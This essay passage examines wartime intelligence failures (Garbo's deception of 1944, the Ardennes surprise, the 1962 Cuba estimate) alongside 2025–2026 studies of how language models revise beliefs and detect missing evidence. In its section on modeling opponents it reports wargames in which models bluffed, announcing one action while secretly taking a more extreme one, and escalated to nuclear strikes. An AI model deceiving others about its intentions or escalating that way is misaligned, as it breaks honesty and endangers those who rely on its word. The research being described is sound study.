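The Luftwaffe rarely got aircraft over southeast England, so it could not photograph the camps and harbors thoroughly, and Germany had no independent agent in Britain who could check them. Germany also did not know that the British were reading its messages and could therefore tailor the false reports to its questions. A machine could not have supplied the missing photographs, but it could have flagged that the estimate of 80 divisions depended on very few independent observations. A later section covers formal methods for detecting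 coordination between channels.

Each week without a landing at Calais was also evidence that none was coming. Suppose that on June 6 an analyst was 80 percent sure a larger landing would follow there, and thought that such a landing, if planned, had a one-in-three chance of coming in any given week. Each week without one would multiply the odds by two-thirds. After four weeks the odds would have dropped from 4 to 1 to about 0.8 to 1, a probability of 44 percent. On these assumptions the analyst would have stopped favoring Calais early in July, some weeks before the Germans released most of the infantry.

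Garbo's message of June 9 gave the Germans a reason not to treat the weeks without a landing at Calais as evidence that none was coming. If the Allies were waiting for the German reserves to leave Calais, they would not land there while the reserves stayed. On that assumption, a week without a landing was about equally probable whether or not the Allies were planning one. The German command kept its troops at Calais, so the same explanation continued to account for the lack of an attack.

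### EvolveCast and the size of revisions

A language model would have abandoned the belief in a Calais landing sooner only if it revised its beliefs properly as reports came in. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) uses a benchmark called EvolveCast to test whether models do this. The benchmark has 1,613 pairs, each matching a yes-or-no question from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts of future events, with a later news item. A model rates the event's likelihood from 1 to 10 without the news, and then again with it. The paper compares the change in the model's rating with the change in Metaculus's combined forecast.

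A model's forecast counted as a match if it moved in the same direction as the human forecasters' or if neither moved. The six models matched on between 21 and 35 percent of the pairs, no better than picking among the three directions at random. On average, their forecasts were further from the human ones after the news than before it. The models did better when asked only whether the news should raise the forecast, lower it or leave it unchanged, and the best then matched on 49 percent. Supplying all the news since the question opened, instead of only the latest item, made the two larger models tested this way less accurate.

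Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models revise too little, but their results show more clearly that the models revise inconsistently. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, notes that the main text of the EvolveCast paper does not directly compare how far models and humans moved. A ten-point scale also cannot register a change of two or three percentage points, and something other than the news item may have moved the human forecasters. The models were small even for 2025, with at most 8 billion parameters.

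Newer models at least tend to revise their judgments in the right direction. Jhang tested 15 setups, using models that included Claude Sonnet 5.5 and a version of GPT-6.1. Each model judged an everyday statement and then received one sentence that made it more or less likely. In all 15, the average judgment moved the right way, by 16 to 29 percentage points. When the prompt introduced the same sentence with "Someone said that," the change was 2 to 9 points smaller in 13 of the setups. An agent's reports are mostly hearsay, so some discount is reasonable, but the experiment had no correct answer for how large it should be.

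### Models that have already committed themselves

In June 1944 the Germans had an established forecast and received new reports every day. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak et al., 2026) created a similar situation by replaying the news from January to March 2026 one day at a time. AI agents, which are language models that can search and act over many steps, forecast 330 real events and could revise their forecasts at any time.

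GPT 5.5, the best of the five models tested, finished with 24.8 percent of its top answers correct. The researchers also asked it each question from scratch one day before the outcome, giving it all the news to date but none of its earlier forecasts, and it got 31.2 percent right. The earlier forecasts may not explain the whole difference, because the model could also focus fully on each question.

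In a second experiment, Goel and colleagues gave every agent the weakest agent's initial forecasts to isolate the effect of a bad start. None recovered even to the score for making no forecasts, although they received feedback that they were doing badly. The researchers also saw agents treat conclusions from their own notes as established facts, much as Foreign Armies West had treated divisions already on its list. On several questions that people were also betting on, however, GPT 5.5 revised its forecasts at the same time as the betting market or earlier.

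Models held on to their first answers even more firmly in *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026). Eight models tried to identify the group behind a series of cyberattacks as 15 to 25 pieces of evidence arrived over four to six turns. In 78.5 percent of 400 trials, the model named the same group throughout. About 326 of the trials began with a wrong answer, and only seven of those ended with the right one. However, Salimi and colleagues switched off or minimized the models' step-by-step reasoning, and several of the models were small. Some models may also never have had the knowledge to name the right group.

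Sometimes a language model recognizes contrary evidence and still keeps its answer. In *DERELAB* (2026), a test of reasoning with rules and exceptions, GPT-5-mini correctly labeled 95.4 percent of one set of updates as weakening a conclusion, but gave the right answer about the conclusion itself only 20.3 percent of the time. Another model in the test showed almost none of this bias, so not all language models have it.

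Searching for evidence can make an early belief more influential. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the order of the first results affected answers more when agents searched for themselves than when they received all the evidence at once. When the user suggested a wrong hypothesis, some agents found less evidence against it, some opened less of that evidence, and others read it and still answered wrongly.

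More reasoning does not reliably correct a failure to revise a belief. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a model's starting belief predicts which way its belief will move. Under Bayes' rule it should not, because a reasoner who expects to become more confident later should already be more confident. In 51 of 54 setups with step-by-step reasoning, the models drifted further towards the side they had started on. These were older models, such as GPT-4o, and most of the drift came from their own reasoning, without new outside evidence.

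### Models that overreact

Two studies from autumn 2026 found the opposite fault in language models. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 16 experimental results, one at a time, and after each one asked how probable a biological hypothesis was. They checked whether revisions of a given size matched the actual change in the odds that the hypothesis was true. Every model revised too much, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The worst, a small open model answering without reasoning, made changes about eight times larger than the evidence justified. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that models choosing experiments overreacted to new data, and ruled out excessive attachment to prior beliefs.

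The findings are compatible if the fault depends on the task. The biology models received numerical results and had to state a new probability each time. The cyberattack models had to name one culprit, and could become less sure without changing their answer. In *FutureSim*, an agent had to decide which of hundreds of forecasts to reopen. This explanation is a guess, because no one has yet varied these conditions separately in a single experiment.

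Either fault would have helped Garbo. A model that overreacted to new evidence would have given too much weight to his message of June 9, and one that failed to revise its first answer would have kept predicting a landing at Calais through July. The German command made both errors. It believed in new Allied divisions on slight evidence, then would not give up the conclusions it had drawn from them.

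### Possible remedies

Training can correct how much a model revises its estimates, at least within one field. Igoe and colleagues trained an open model with a score that rewards honest probabilities, and its revisions became close to the right size on average. They had thousands of training cases, each with a known answer. An intelligence service has far fewer settled cases, and may not know which of its past reports were plants.

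The *FutureSim* results suggest a simpler precaution, having a fresh copy of the model periodically read the whole file without seeing the previous estimate. On June 10, 1944, its estimate would probably still have been Calais, because British intelligence had supplied much of the file. A month later, it might have detected that the predicted landing had not come and that nobody had captured a soldier from the divisions supposed to make it.

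Another approach is to have the model estimate the likelihood ratio of each new item and leave the arithmetic to a formula that applies Bayes' rule. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes such a system and warns that simple multiplication counts related evidence more than once. If five of Garbo's sub-agents each sent a report with a likelihood ratio of 2, the formula would multiply the odds by 32. The proposed correction raises each ratio to a power below one. With a power of one-fifth, the five reports together would multiply the odds by 2, as a single report would. But the analyst would have to suspect that all five reports came from one man before choosing that power.

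## The Ardennes, 1944: silence from a trusted source

Unlike the Germans in the summer of 1944, who had too few independent sources to check their agents' reports, the Allies had plenty of sources that autumn. But they had come to depend on one that seldom failed them. On December 16 the Germans attacked through the Ardennes, a hilly forest in Belgium and Luxembourg where one American corps held a front of 70 to 90 miles. The attack, which began the Battle of the Bulge, surprised American and British commanders. *The Ardennes Campaign*, a 1980 talk by Pogue, the historian of Eisenhower's headquarters, puts Allied casualties at about 70,000 and the delay to the Allied timetable at four to six weeks.

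### Ultra as the test of other reports

Ultra was the intelligence Britain obtained by decrypting German messages at Bletchley Park. German units enciphered their Morse messages on the Enigma machine, and Hitler and the major headquarters used a separate cipher for teleprinter traffic. Bletchley's staff read both ciphers, translated each message, added notes on the context and sent it to specially appointed officers at the main Allied headquarters.

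Ultra consisted of what German officers told each other in messages they thought were secret, whereas an agent might lie and a prisoner might be misinformed. The Allies had used it to check whether their own deception before Normandy was working. After a German counterattack at Avranches in August, General Patton's Third Army began holding a special Ultra briefing every morning.

*A Historic Failure in the Social Domain* (Van Doren, 2005) describes how two American headquarters used Ultra differently. At General Omar Bradley's 12th Army Group, which commanded most of the American forces, the officer who tracked German units used Ultra to guide the interpretation of other sources and to stop reports that contradicted it. In the Third Army, the intelligence chief, Oscar Koch, kept Ultra from the officer who tracked German units, had him work out their positions from all the other sources, and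 then compared the result with Ultra.

### How the Germans hid the offensive

The Germans called the operation *Wacht am Rhein*, or "Watch on the Rhine," after a patriotic song about defending the river. Their cover story was that the tank forces assembling near Cologne would counterattack when the Allies advanced towards the Rhine. The Allies were planning such an advance and expected the Germans to resist it, so the story fitted what they already believed. Like the ultimatum story of 1941, it gave an innocent reason for a build-up too large to hide.

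The command hid the rest by denial. It sent orders by courier and telephone line and forbade ground troops to use radios. Many senior officers learned their objectives only about a week before the attack, and the soldiers learned theirs the night before. EUCMH's *German Deception Plan* (2025) adds that the command banned cooking fires and sent inspectors who could dismiss a commander on the spot. It also removed Alsatians and others from front-line units because it feared they would desert and talk.

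The Germans took these precautions against spies, aircraft and ordinary eavesdropping. They deprived Ultra of the attack orders without knowing that it existed.

### The signs that appeared

The radio ban did not cover the railways or the air force, and it could not stop a foreign ambassador from reporting home. Van Doren counts 29 decrypted German messages or groups of messages about the preparations between September 18 and December 15. Together with the Japanese diplomatic traffic, they showed the following:

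- In early September Hitler told Oshima, the Japanese ambassador, that he would open a large offensive in the west at the beginning of November. In mid-November the German foreign minister told Oshima that the plan still stood, though he gave no date.
- From September several of the best tank divisions were refitting in a new Sixth Panzer Army, and in November railway messages showed it moving to the west bank of the Rhine.
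- In November the air force gathered fighters in the Rhineland. They neither defended German cities nor supported the troops already fighting in the west.
- From November 24 the German army group asked almost daily for photographs of the Ardennes. Five days later it began asking for photographs of the bridges over the Meuse, the river beyond the forest.
- On December 10 an air force message disclosed that SS units were keeping radio silence.

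The historian Antony Beevor's account, as reproduced in a blog post (johnshaplin, 2019), dates the discovery of this radio silence to December 1. It also mentions an October decrypt in which Hitler wanted volunteers who knew English and American idiom for a special force in the west.

Soldiers at the front noticed other signs. Captain Joe Soya's company, in the middle of the threatened sector, kept meeting German patrols that withdrew without fighting, and heard heavy vehicles every night. When he reported this on December 13, his battalion commander asked whether he was getting nervous. Farther north, an American radio-monitoring company located eight German divisions in an area where headquarters listed four. The company's lieutenant trusted the headquarters figure and refused to send in its new map of the divisions.

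Van Doren searched six histories for front-line reports of this kind from December 13 to 15. He found 24, of which four reached First Army, which held the sector, and one reached Bradley. The Army's official history, quoted in Military History Visualized's *Why were the Allies surprised?*, identifies seven signs in army corps reports from those three days, but only "with the advantage of hindsight."

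Several intelligence officers nevertheless came close to predicting the attack. On December 7 Kenneth Strong, Eisenhower's intelligence chief, suggested that the German reserves might strike the weak American corps in the Ardennes. Two days later Koch showed Patton that nine German divisions faced that corps, five of them in reserve. According to the U.S. Army's *Third Army G2 Predicts Battle of the Bulge, 9 December 1944*, Koch estimated that the enemy had a two-to-one advantage in the area. Patton kept preparing his own offensive but ordered outline plans for meeting an attack to his north.

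On December 10, First Army's intelligence chief, Monk Dickson, predicted an all-out counteroffensive, but he expected it farther north. On the night of December 14 he exclaimed, "It is the Ardennes!" Pogue doubts that Dickson was as sure as he later claimed, because Dickson was on leave in Paris when the attack came. When Strong gave Bradley his warning in person on the 14th, Bradley replied, "Let them come!"

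### Why the Allies were surprised

Bradley later blamed his intelligence staff for treating Ultra as "virtually infallible" and neglecting other sources. Pogue largely agrees. Staffs found an innocent explanation for each sign of an attack, because they assumed that Ultra would have revealed one. When German units arrived in the Ardennes, the staffs supposed that they were replacing tired ones, as happened on the American side. They took strict German orders to save fuel as evidence that the enemy was running out, although the Germans were saving it for the offensive.

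Van Doren rejects Bradley's excuse. Field headquarters were still receiving 40 to 50 Ultra messages a day about the western front and combining them with other intelligence. On November 17 Bradley's own staff had warned that the Germans could mass two divisions and fifty tanks close to the lines without any source detecting them. Van Doren thinks Bradley missed the danger because he was absorbed in a struggle with British Field Marshal Montgomery over who would lead the advance into Germany.

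The message counts refute Pogue's remark that nothing was coming from Ultra, but they do not show that the staffs relied on it sensibly. An officer can read all the other sources and still wait for Ultra to confirm them. The practice at Bradley's headquarters, where Ultra could override other reports, encouraged this. Koch's headquarters kept the sources apart and gave one of the best warnings. But one headquarters is weak evidence for the method, and Koch also had his own army's northern flank to worry about.

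The other explanation is that the Allies thought Germany too weak to attack and its commander too sensible to try. Bradley's last intelligence summary before the attack described the German army as close to collapse. His staff had asked a well-known journalist to make the summaries livelier because nobody was reading them. Montgomery's intelligence officer wrote that a surprise before Christmas would be likely if Hitler were running the war, but that the cautious Field Marshal von Rundstedt was in charge. Rundstedt did dislike the plan, but Hitler had imposed it on him.

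This second explanation accounts for why the Allies discounted Oshima's reports. Reliance on decrypts cannot explain this, because those reports were decrypts too. That November they described Hitler as planning operations again and determined to attack. Only months earlier, General Marshall, the head of the US Army, had called Oshima's messages the main source on Hitler's intentions. Commanders gave more weight to the absence of an attack order, which fit their belief that Germany was beaten, than to what Hitler and his foreign minister had said.

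### How much the silence was worth

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which the lack of an attack order should have changed that belief. Suppose an analyst gives a German attack a 10 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 9. Ultra has a good record, so the analyst thinks the probability of decrypting no attack order is only 0.2 if an attack is coming. If none is coming, that probability is 0.9, which allows for a few misleading messages. Multiplying the odds by 0.2/0.9 gives 2 to 81, so the estimate falls to about 2 percent.

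Now suppose the analyst allows an even chance that an enemy preparing to attack has stopped using radio, which would make silence certain. The probability of silence before an attack becomes half of 1 plus half of 0.2, or 0.6. The odds of an attack fall only to 2 to 27, or about 7 percent.

Neither figure would alarm a general, but the difference matters once other evidence arrives. Suppose two independent signs appear, each five times as likely if an attack is coming as if one is not. Together they multiply the odds of an attack by 25. An analyst who started from 2 percent would then put the chance at 38 percent and still think an attack unlikely, while one who had allowed for a radio ban would put it at 65 percent.

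The decrypt about the SS units revealed a ban on transmissions. Once an analyst knows this, the lack of transmissions no longer counts against an attack, and the estimate returns to 10 percent. If armies impose such bans three times as often before an attack as at other times, the ban itself raises the estimate to 25 percent.

Choosing the 0.2 is the hard part. The Allies had formed their opinion of Ultra largely while the Germans were fighting abroad and depended on radio. By December the Germans were back behind their own frontier and had a good telephone network, so silence would have been more likely even without a ban.

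### Whether a model notices what is missing

A language model working from a large file can use only what somebody has collected and a search program has found. At Bradley's headquarters, it would not have had the monitoring company's map or 23 of the 24 front-line reports.

A model could have made better use of the intelligence that didn't come from Ultra. After the war Pogue had an assistant collect every unit's intelligence reports from September 1 to December 16 and set out what the Allies knew in each week or ten-day period. Pogue was astonished by how good a picture the reports gave without Ultra. A model could have done this work as the reports arrived, though Pogue and his assistant already knew what to look for.

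The model might still have mistaken the lack of an attack order in the decrypts for evidence that no attack was coming. If an officer asked whether the Germans were about to attack and the decrypts contained no order, the model should have answered that the decrypts could not settle the question. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of judgment in *When Absence Is Evidence*. For example, they asked models whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title, and showed them a list of titles without it. The correct answer was no if the list was the complete index, but unknown if it was the top 20 search results.

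With a plain prompt, the three models wrongly answered "no" in 37, 41 and 76 percent of the cases where the evidence was insufficient. They did worst when they had to infer from the type of source that it was incomplete. Explaining the rule and asking for step-by-step reasoning raised overall accuracy to between 84 and 90 percent, but the models still recognized incomplete evidence in less than a quarter of those harder cases. A file of decrypts is this type of source, since it doesn't list the orders sent by telephone. All three models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, were small, and larger models may do better.

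Part of the difficulty may lie in how language models process text. In *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), models compared a document with a copy that had some lines removed. They were much worse at finding missing lines than added ones. Fu and colleagues suggest that a model's attention mechanism, which links each word to relevant words elsewhere, has nothing to link to where a line is gone. Marking each gap with a placeholder improved the scores greatly. Those models are now old, and an analyst cannot mark a gap without knowing where it is.

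A more recent experiment found the same weakness and a partial remedy. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, had models check medical notes against transcripts of the consultations. When the flaw was an added or altered fact, the models scored the flawed note below a correct one in 79 to 94 percent of pairs, counting ties as half. When the flaw was a missing fact, they did so in 50 to 63 percent of pairs, where 50 percent is chance. The models did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The better of two such methods caught 37 percent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6 percent of the sound ones.

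An intelligence staff could similarly have a model list what an army must do before attacking, then mark each step as seen, not seen, or impossible to see. In December 1944 the list would have shown tanks, trains, fighters and reconnaissance as seen, and attack orders as impossible to see if the Germans were using telephones. Fox and colleagues could take their list from a transcript, but an analyst would have to work out what this enemy needed to do.

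A model that lacks an answer may also invent one. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with factual questions that models are allowed to decline. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct, including refusals. In the current version of the test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, two Gemini 4 models had the lowest rate, 4 percent. A very small model came next with 8 percent, so a low rate does not require much knowledge.

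Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, answering 79 percent of the questions correctly. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was 67, so it answered about 12 percent of the questions wrongly. That is more than half of the 21 percent it did not get right. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this share fell from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Developers can evidently reduce guessing, but these questions all have known answers, so the test does not measure whether a model can tell that its documents leave an enemy's plans uncertain.

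## Cuba, 1962: judging an opponent by one's own logic

In September 1962, American analysts had to judge Soviet plans for Cuba from inconclusive evidence. Soviet ships were carrying weapons and men to the island, 90 miles from Florida, where Fidel Castro led a communist government. The year before, a CIA-organized invasion by Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had failed to overthrow him. On September 19, the US intelligence agencies concluded that Moscow was unlikely to base long-range nuclear missiles in Cuba, although the first had arrived eleven days earlier.

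An American U-2 reconnaissance plane photographed a missile site on October 14, which set off the Cuban missile crisis. The crisis ended two weeks later when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return, President Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey.

### Operation Anadyr

At first only five officers of the Soviet General Staff planned the operation, and they wrote the plan by hand to keep it from typists. *Soviet Deception in the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hansen, 2002) describes how they disguised it. They named it Anadyr, after a river in the far northeast of Siberia, to suggest an exercise in the Arctic. Many of the units sailed to the Caribbean with skis, felt boots and fleece-lined parkas. The missile engineers thought they were going to Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic island used for nuclear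 tests.

The ships loaded at eight ports. Crews put tractors and harvesters on the top deck and shielded crated weapons from infrared photography with metal sheets. The troops stayed below deck in heat of 120 degrees Fahrenheit or more and came up in small groups at night. A captain learned his destination only in the Atlantic, when he opened a sealed envelope in front of a KGB officer. When Turkish pilots approached to guide the ships through the straits out of the Black Sea, the crews lowered parcels of vodka and caviar to the pilots to keep them from coming aboard.

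Soviet officials meanwhile told Washington that the weapons were defensive. On September 4 Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin assured Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, that Moscow would put no surface-to-surface missiles in Cuba. The Soviet news agency TASS said much the same on September 11. On October 18 Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko repeated the assurance to the president, who already had the photographs.

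According to a former Cuban officer, Cuban intelligence tried a subtler method. It leaked accurate reports of the missiles through Miami exile groups that the CIA did not believe. It also held back some 17,000 letters in which Cubans mentioned Soviet troops and missiles, then released them in late September, expecting the CIA to ignore them. Hansen cautions that this is the only such account.

### The September estimate

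In 1962, the United States Intelligence Board issued *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (SNIE 85-3-62), a special national intelligence estimate, which is a joint judgment of the US intelligence agencies on an urgent question. Sherman Kent, who headed the CIA's Board of National Estimates, oversaw the drafting.

The argument began with Soviet aims. Moscow valued Cuba mainly for political reasons, so the buildup was meant to protect Castro from an American attempt to overthrow him. The weapons analysts had identified, chiefly antiaircraft missiles and coastal defenses, fitted that purpose. The Soviets also evidently understood that an offensive base might provoke an American invasion, and they would then lose the ally they were trying to protect. The Soviets might be tempted to add light bombers, submarines or more short-range missiles, depending on whether they thought Washington would tolerate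 them.

The analysts then considered medium- and intermediate-range missiles, the kinds that were in fact on their way. They acknowledged that these would give Moscow a considerable military advantage, but thought a submarine base more likely. They judged that either step would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and with Soviet policy as they understood it, and would show a "far greater willingness to increase the level of risk" than Moscow had shown before. The conclusions gave no numerical probability.

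Kent concedes a gap in this argument in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964). His staff did not consider that Moscow might think long-range missiles would deter an American invasion better than antiaircraft missiles could. According to *The Perils of Analysis* (Smith, 2007), Khrushchev did think so, and he expected that the United States would not dare to act against the missiles once they were operational. The analysts had correctly identified his motive but had not seen that the missiles would serve it.

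### McCone's dissent

John McCone, the director of the CIA, disagreed with his own analysts. As early as August 10 he told a meeting of senior officials that Moscow might put medium-range missiles in Cuba. *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba*, an internal review (Lehman, 1962), records that he argued Moscow could justify them by pointing to American missiles in Italy and Turkey. McCone also thought the Soviets knew they were behind in nuclear missiles and would want to catch up.

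On August 29 a U-2 photographed sites for the SA-2, an antiaircraft missile that could shoot down a U-2. McCone remarked that the Soviets weren't installing them "to protect the cane cutters" but "to blind our reconnaissance eye." Most officials were less alarmed because Moscow had already given antiaircraft missiles to Indonesia, Egypt and Iraq without sending nuclear missiles afterward.

*The "Photo Gap" that Delayed Discovery of Missiles* (Holland, 2005) explains why McCone persuaded so few people. He was a conservative Republican in a Democratic administration, and he weakened his case by proposing a staged attack on the American base at Guantánamo as a pretext for overthrowing Castro. He then left for his honeymoon on the French Riviera and argued his case by cable for most of September. Kent later said that even if McCone had stayed in Washington, the other agencies and the president's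 four leading experts on the Soviet Union would have opposed him.

McCone was right about the missiles, but partly for the wrong reason. Historical research cited by Smith suggests that Khrushchev mainly feared losing Cuba and that catching up in missiles came second. McCone also judged Moscow by what Washington had done when he drew the parallel with Turkey, though this happened to lead him to the right answer.

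### False reports and missing photographs

Refugees and travelers had been reporting missiles in Cuba long before any arrived. In July a CIA memorandum said that U-2 flights had disproved recurring reports of missile bases. Other informants described Mongolian and Chinese troops, or weapons hidden in caves. Kent recalled that aerial photographs had repeatedly proved ground observers wrong.

Until early September the analysts were therefore right to doubt reports of long-range missiles. The danger was that they would doubt new reports just as much after the missiles arrived. A record of false alarms shows how often people report missiles when none are there. An analyst also needs to know how often, and in how much detail, people would report real ones.

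The CIA circulated its first credible human-source report of the missiles on September 21, two days after the estimate (Keeley, 2022, *HUMINT Reports Raised Suspicions about Soviet Missiles in Cuba*). The agency's inspector general later found that eight of the more than a thousand reports from the preceding six months could be connected with the missiles. Kent thought two or three of the eight should have made the analysts pause, though none had reached them before September 19.

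Photographs could have settled the matter, but the administration had restricted the flights. At a White House meeting on September 10, Secretary of State Dean Rusk worried that the loss of a U-2 over Cuba would cause an international uproar and domestic demands for an invasion. The officials replaced a planned flight over the island with four shorter ones, two that would stay over international waters and two that would briefly cross central and eastern Cuba. Bad weather then delayed them.

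Missile equipment reached the San Cristóbal area in western Cuba on September 17 or 18, but no U-2 photographed that area until October 14. Meanwhile, officials used photographs from the restricted flights to answer critics in Congress who said there were missiles in Cuba. As in the Ardennes, they were reassured by a lack of evidence from a source that could not have detected what worried them. On October 4 McCone produced a map showing how much of the island had not been photographed for a month, and the policy began to change.

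The photo gap also limits how much better analysis could have helped. Hansen thinks analysts trained to look for deception would probably have uncovered the missiles long before October 14. They might have asked why Moscow was hiding these shipments even more carefully than its usual arms deliveries. But the missile equipment had been at San Cristóbal for only about four weeks when the U-2 found it, so suspicion would have helped mainly by getting an aircraft there sooner.

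### Kent's defense and the critics' reply

Kent admitted that the estimate was wrong but defended its reasoning. The analysts had no evidence that Moscow would base missiles in Cuba, so they looked at how the Soviets had behaved in earlier crises and found consistent caution. He rejected the two easy alternatives of listing everything Moscow might do or predicting the worst. A list would not help anyone plan, and officials would either stop listening to constant alarms or be frightened into bad decisions.

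Kent thought the real error was Khrushchev's. The analysts missed the decision because they "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake." Kent even felt somewhat vindicated, because the Americans had reacted as strongly as the estimate had assumed they would.

Critics call this mirror-imaging, or assuming that an opponent weighs drawbacks and risks as the analyst would. Kent bristled at the charge. He wrote that trying to see the world through the opponent's eyes was the first rule of his profession, and that the agency employed experts on the Soviet Union for that purpose. Smith replies that the opponent they imagined was "essentially a Russian-speaking Western rational actor" who understood American public opinion. The estimate rested on the assumption that Moscow knew how angry Americans were about Castro. Smith finds no sign in Kent's essay that anyone had tested it.

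Kent's claim that Khrushchev blundered is also weaker than it looked in 1964. Khrushchev had to retreat in public, and he had risked nuclear war. But he got a US promise not to invade Cuba, which according to the estimate was what he wanted, and the removal of the missiles from Turkey. The Turkish part of the bargain remained a rumor for nearly three decades. An analyst in 1964 who judged the decision by its known results would have thought it more irrational than it was.

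### What precedent would have predicted

A system that relied on precedent would have agreed with Kent. As far as Washington knew, Moscow had never placed missiles of this kind outside Soviet territory. That record made a deployment unlikely but did not rule it out. Laplace's rule of succession gives the chance of a first occurrence, after *n* occasions without one, as 1/(*n* + 2). If an analyst counted ten earlier Soviet programs of military aid, the chance of missiles in the eleventh would be one in twelve, or about 8 percent.

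The probability depends on which precedents the analyst counts. Counting only the three countries that had received antiaircraft missiles gives one in five. McCone instead considered what a superpower does when it has an ally near its rival, and the United States had already put missiles in Turkey.

In early August the CIA told the president that Soviet shipments to Cuba were arriving on an unprecedented scale, and by the end of the month it had counted about 80 voyages by communist-bloc ships in six weeks. A system that compared the buildup with earlier arms deliveries could have detected how poorly they matched and given those precedents less weight.

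AI-assisted analysis could also have put a number on the estimate's main assumption, that Moscow foresaw the American reaction. Suppose there was a 90 percent chance that it did, and that the probability of sending missiles was 2 percent if it did and 50 percent if it did not. The overall chance of missiles is then 0.9 × 2 plus 0.1 × 50, or about 7 percent. If the chance that Moscow misjudged the reaction is 30 percent instead of 10, the overall chance is about 16 percent. In both cases, most of the risk comes from the possibility that Khrushchev did not see things as the analysts did.

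At either figure, "probably no missiles" would have been a reasonable forecast. An event with a 10 percent chance happens one time in ten, so its occurrence does not prove that the forecaster was biased. The CIA's own volume, *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates*, calls the estimate one of the "greatest estimative blunders" in the history of American intelligence. That seems too harsh for a forecast made before any good evidence of missiles had arrived.

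The analysts' bias was to assume they knew how Moscow viewed the risk. If they had presented this as a guess and put the chance of missiles at 10 or 15 percent, officials would have had a stronger reason to photograph western Cuba. Marshall Carter, McCone's deputy, protested against the flight restrictions on the day the Intelligence Board approved the estimate. According to Holland, the estimate's reassuring conclusion made the restrictions harder to reverse.

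### How language models picture opponents

Kent distrusted the practice of having people play the enemy. He recalled an intelligence service that had set up an imitation Kremlin staff, including former communists. The staff soon produced flawless Marxist solutions that Khrushchev would have ignored. A language model asked to play a foreign leader may similarly give a textbook version of the leader's ideology.

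In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play both sides of invented nuclear crises. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games in all. The two leaders in the crises resembled Kennedy and Khrushchev. One was a young, Harvard-educated president who had suffered early setbacks abroad, and the other was an unpredictable party leader of humble origins.

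On each turn a model assessed the situation and its opponent, then forecast the opponent's next move. It then announced an intended action and privately chose its actual one, which could be different, so it could bluff. There were 30 possible actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored them from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only verbal descriptions. Both sides moved at once, and the program occasionally replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one without telling the opponent that this was an accident.

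Claude's forecasts missed by an average of 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 tended to predict milder moves than its opponents made, and Gemini predicted harsher ones. When Claude repeatedly went further than it had announced, GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration." Payne calls this projection, because GPT-5.2 favored restraint itself and did not consider that Claude might be doing it on purpose. The example resembles mirror-imaging, but a few quoted passages cannot show that projection caused GPT-5.2's forecasting errors.

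Claude's announcements were most misleading when the stakes were high. It did roughly what it had announced in 84 percent of its low-level actions. In the middle range, which included nuclear threats, it went further than announced 70 percent of the time. Its opponents could compare its recent announcements and actions, yet did not adapt.

Opponents also relied too heavily on GPT-5.2's past restraint. It was cautious in games without a deadline and lost all four against the other models, but in games with a deadline it became far more aggressive and won six of eight. Near the end of one such game, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's habit of not carrying out its threats and predicted a conventional offensive. GPT-5.2 instead chose a series of nuclear strikes, which the accident rule turned into all-out war. In another game, Gemini remarked that repeated empty threats might hide preparations for a real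 strike, but still forecast something milder. Like the analysts of 1962, it considered the dangerous possibility and then predicted that the established pattern would continue. Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 had built its reputation for restraint deliberately.

### Why the simulation is a poor guide to real crises

Some of what the models seemed to infer about their opponents was already in their instructions. GPT-5.2 described Gemini as prone to dramatic gestures, with a "dangerously high risk tolerance". This closely follows the briefing on the rival leader, although Payne presents the models' character sketches as emerging from play. In 1962 the analysts had to work out for themselves how much risk Khrushchev would accept.

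The rules also rewarded escalation, since the side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory at the other's expense. None of the models chose any of the eight options for making concessions. The scoring did not allow for a trade that benefited both sides, like the one Kennedy and Khrushchev made to end their crisis.

The deadlines came with different scenarios, some of which threatened the player's regime with destruction, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. Twenty-one games are also too few for firm conclusions, and newer models have replaced all three that played.

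Above all, the models were predicting other language models. Payne cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. In that study, the models were more aggressive than the experts and did not properly account for differences between opponents. Forecasting what real governments will do is a better test of whether a model can understand a foreign leader, and researchers have since tried this during an ongoing war.

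## The Yom Kippur War, 1973: an agency's ruling assumption and whether a model would inherit it

The American analysts of 1962 had little evidence of how Khrushchev weighed risks, and filled the gap with their own reasoning. Israeli military intelligence knew much more about Egypt in 1973. Good sources close to the Egyptian leadership had told it what Egypt thought it needed before going to war, but Egypt's leaders had since changed their minds.

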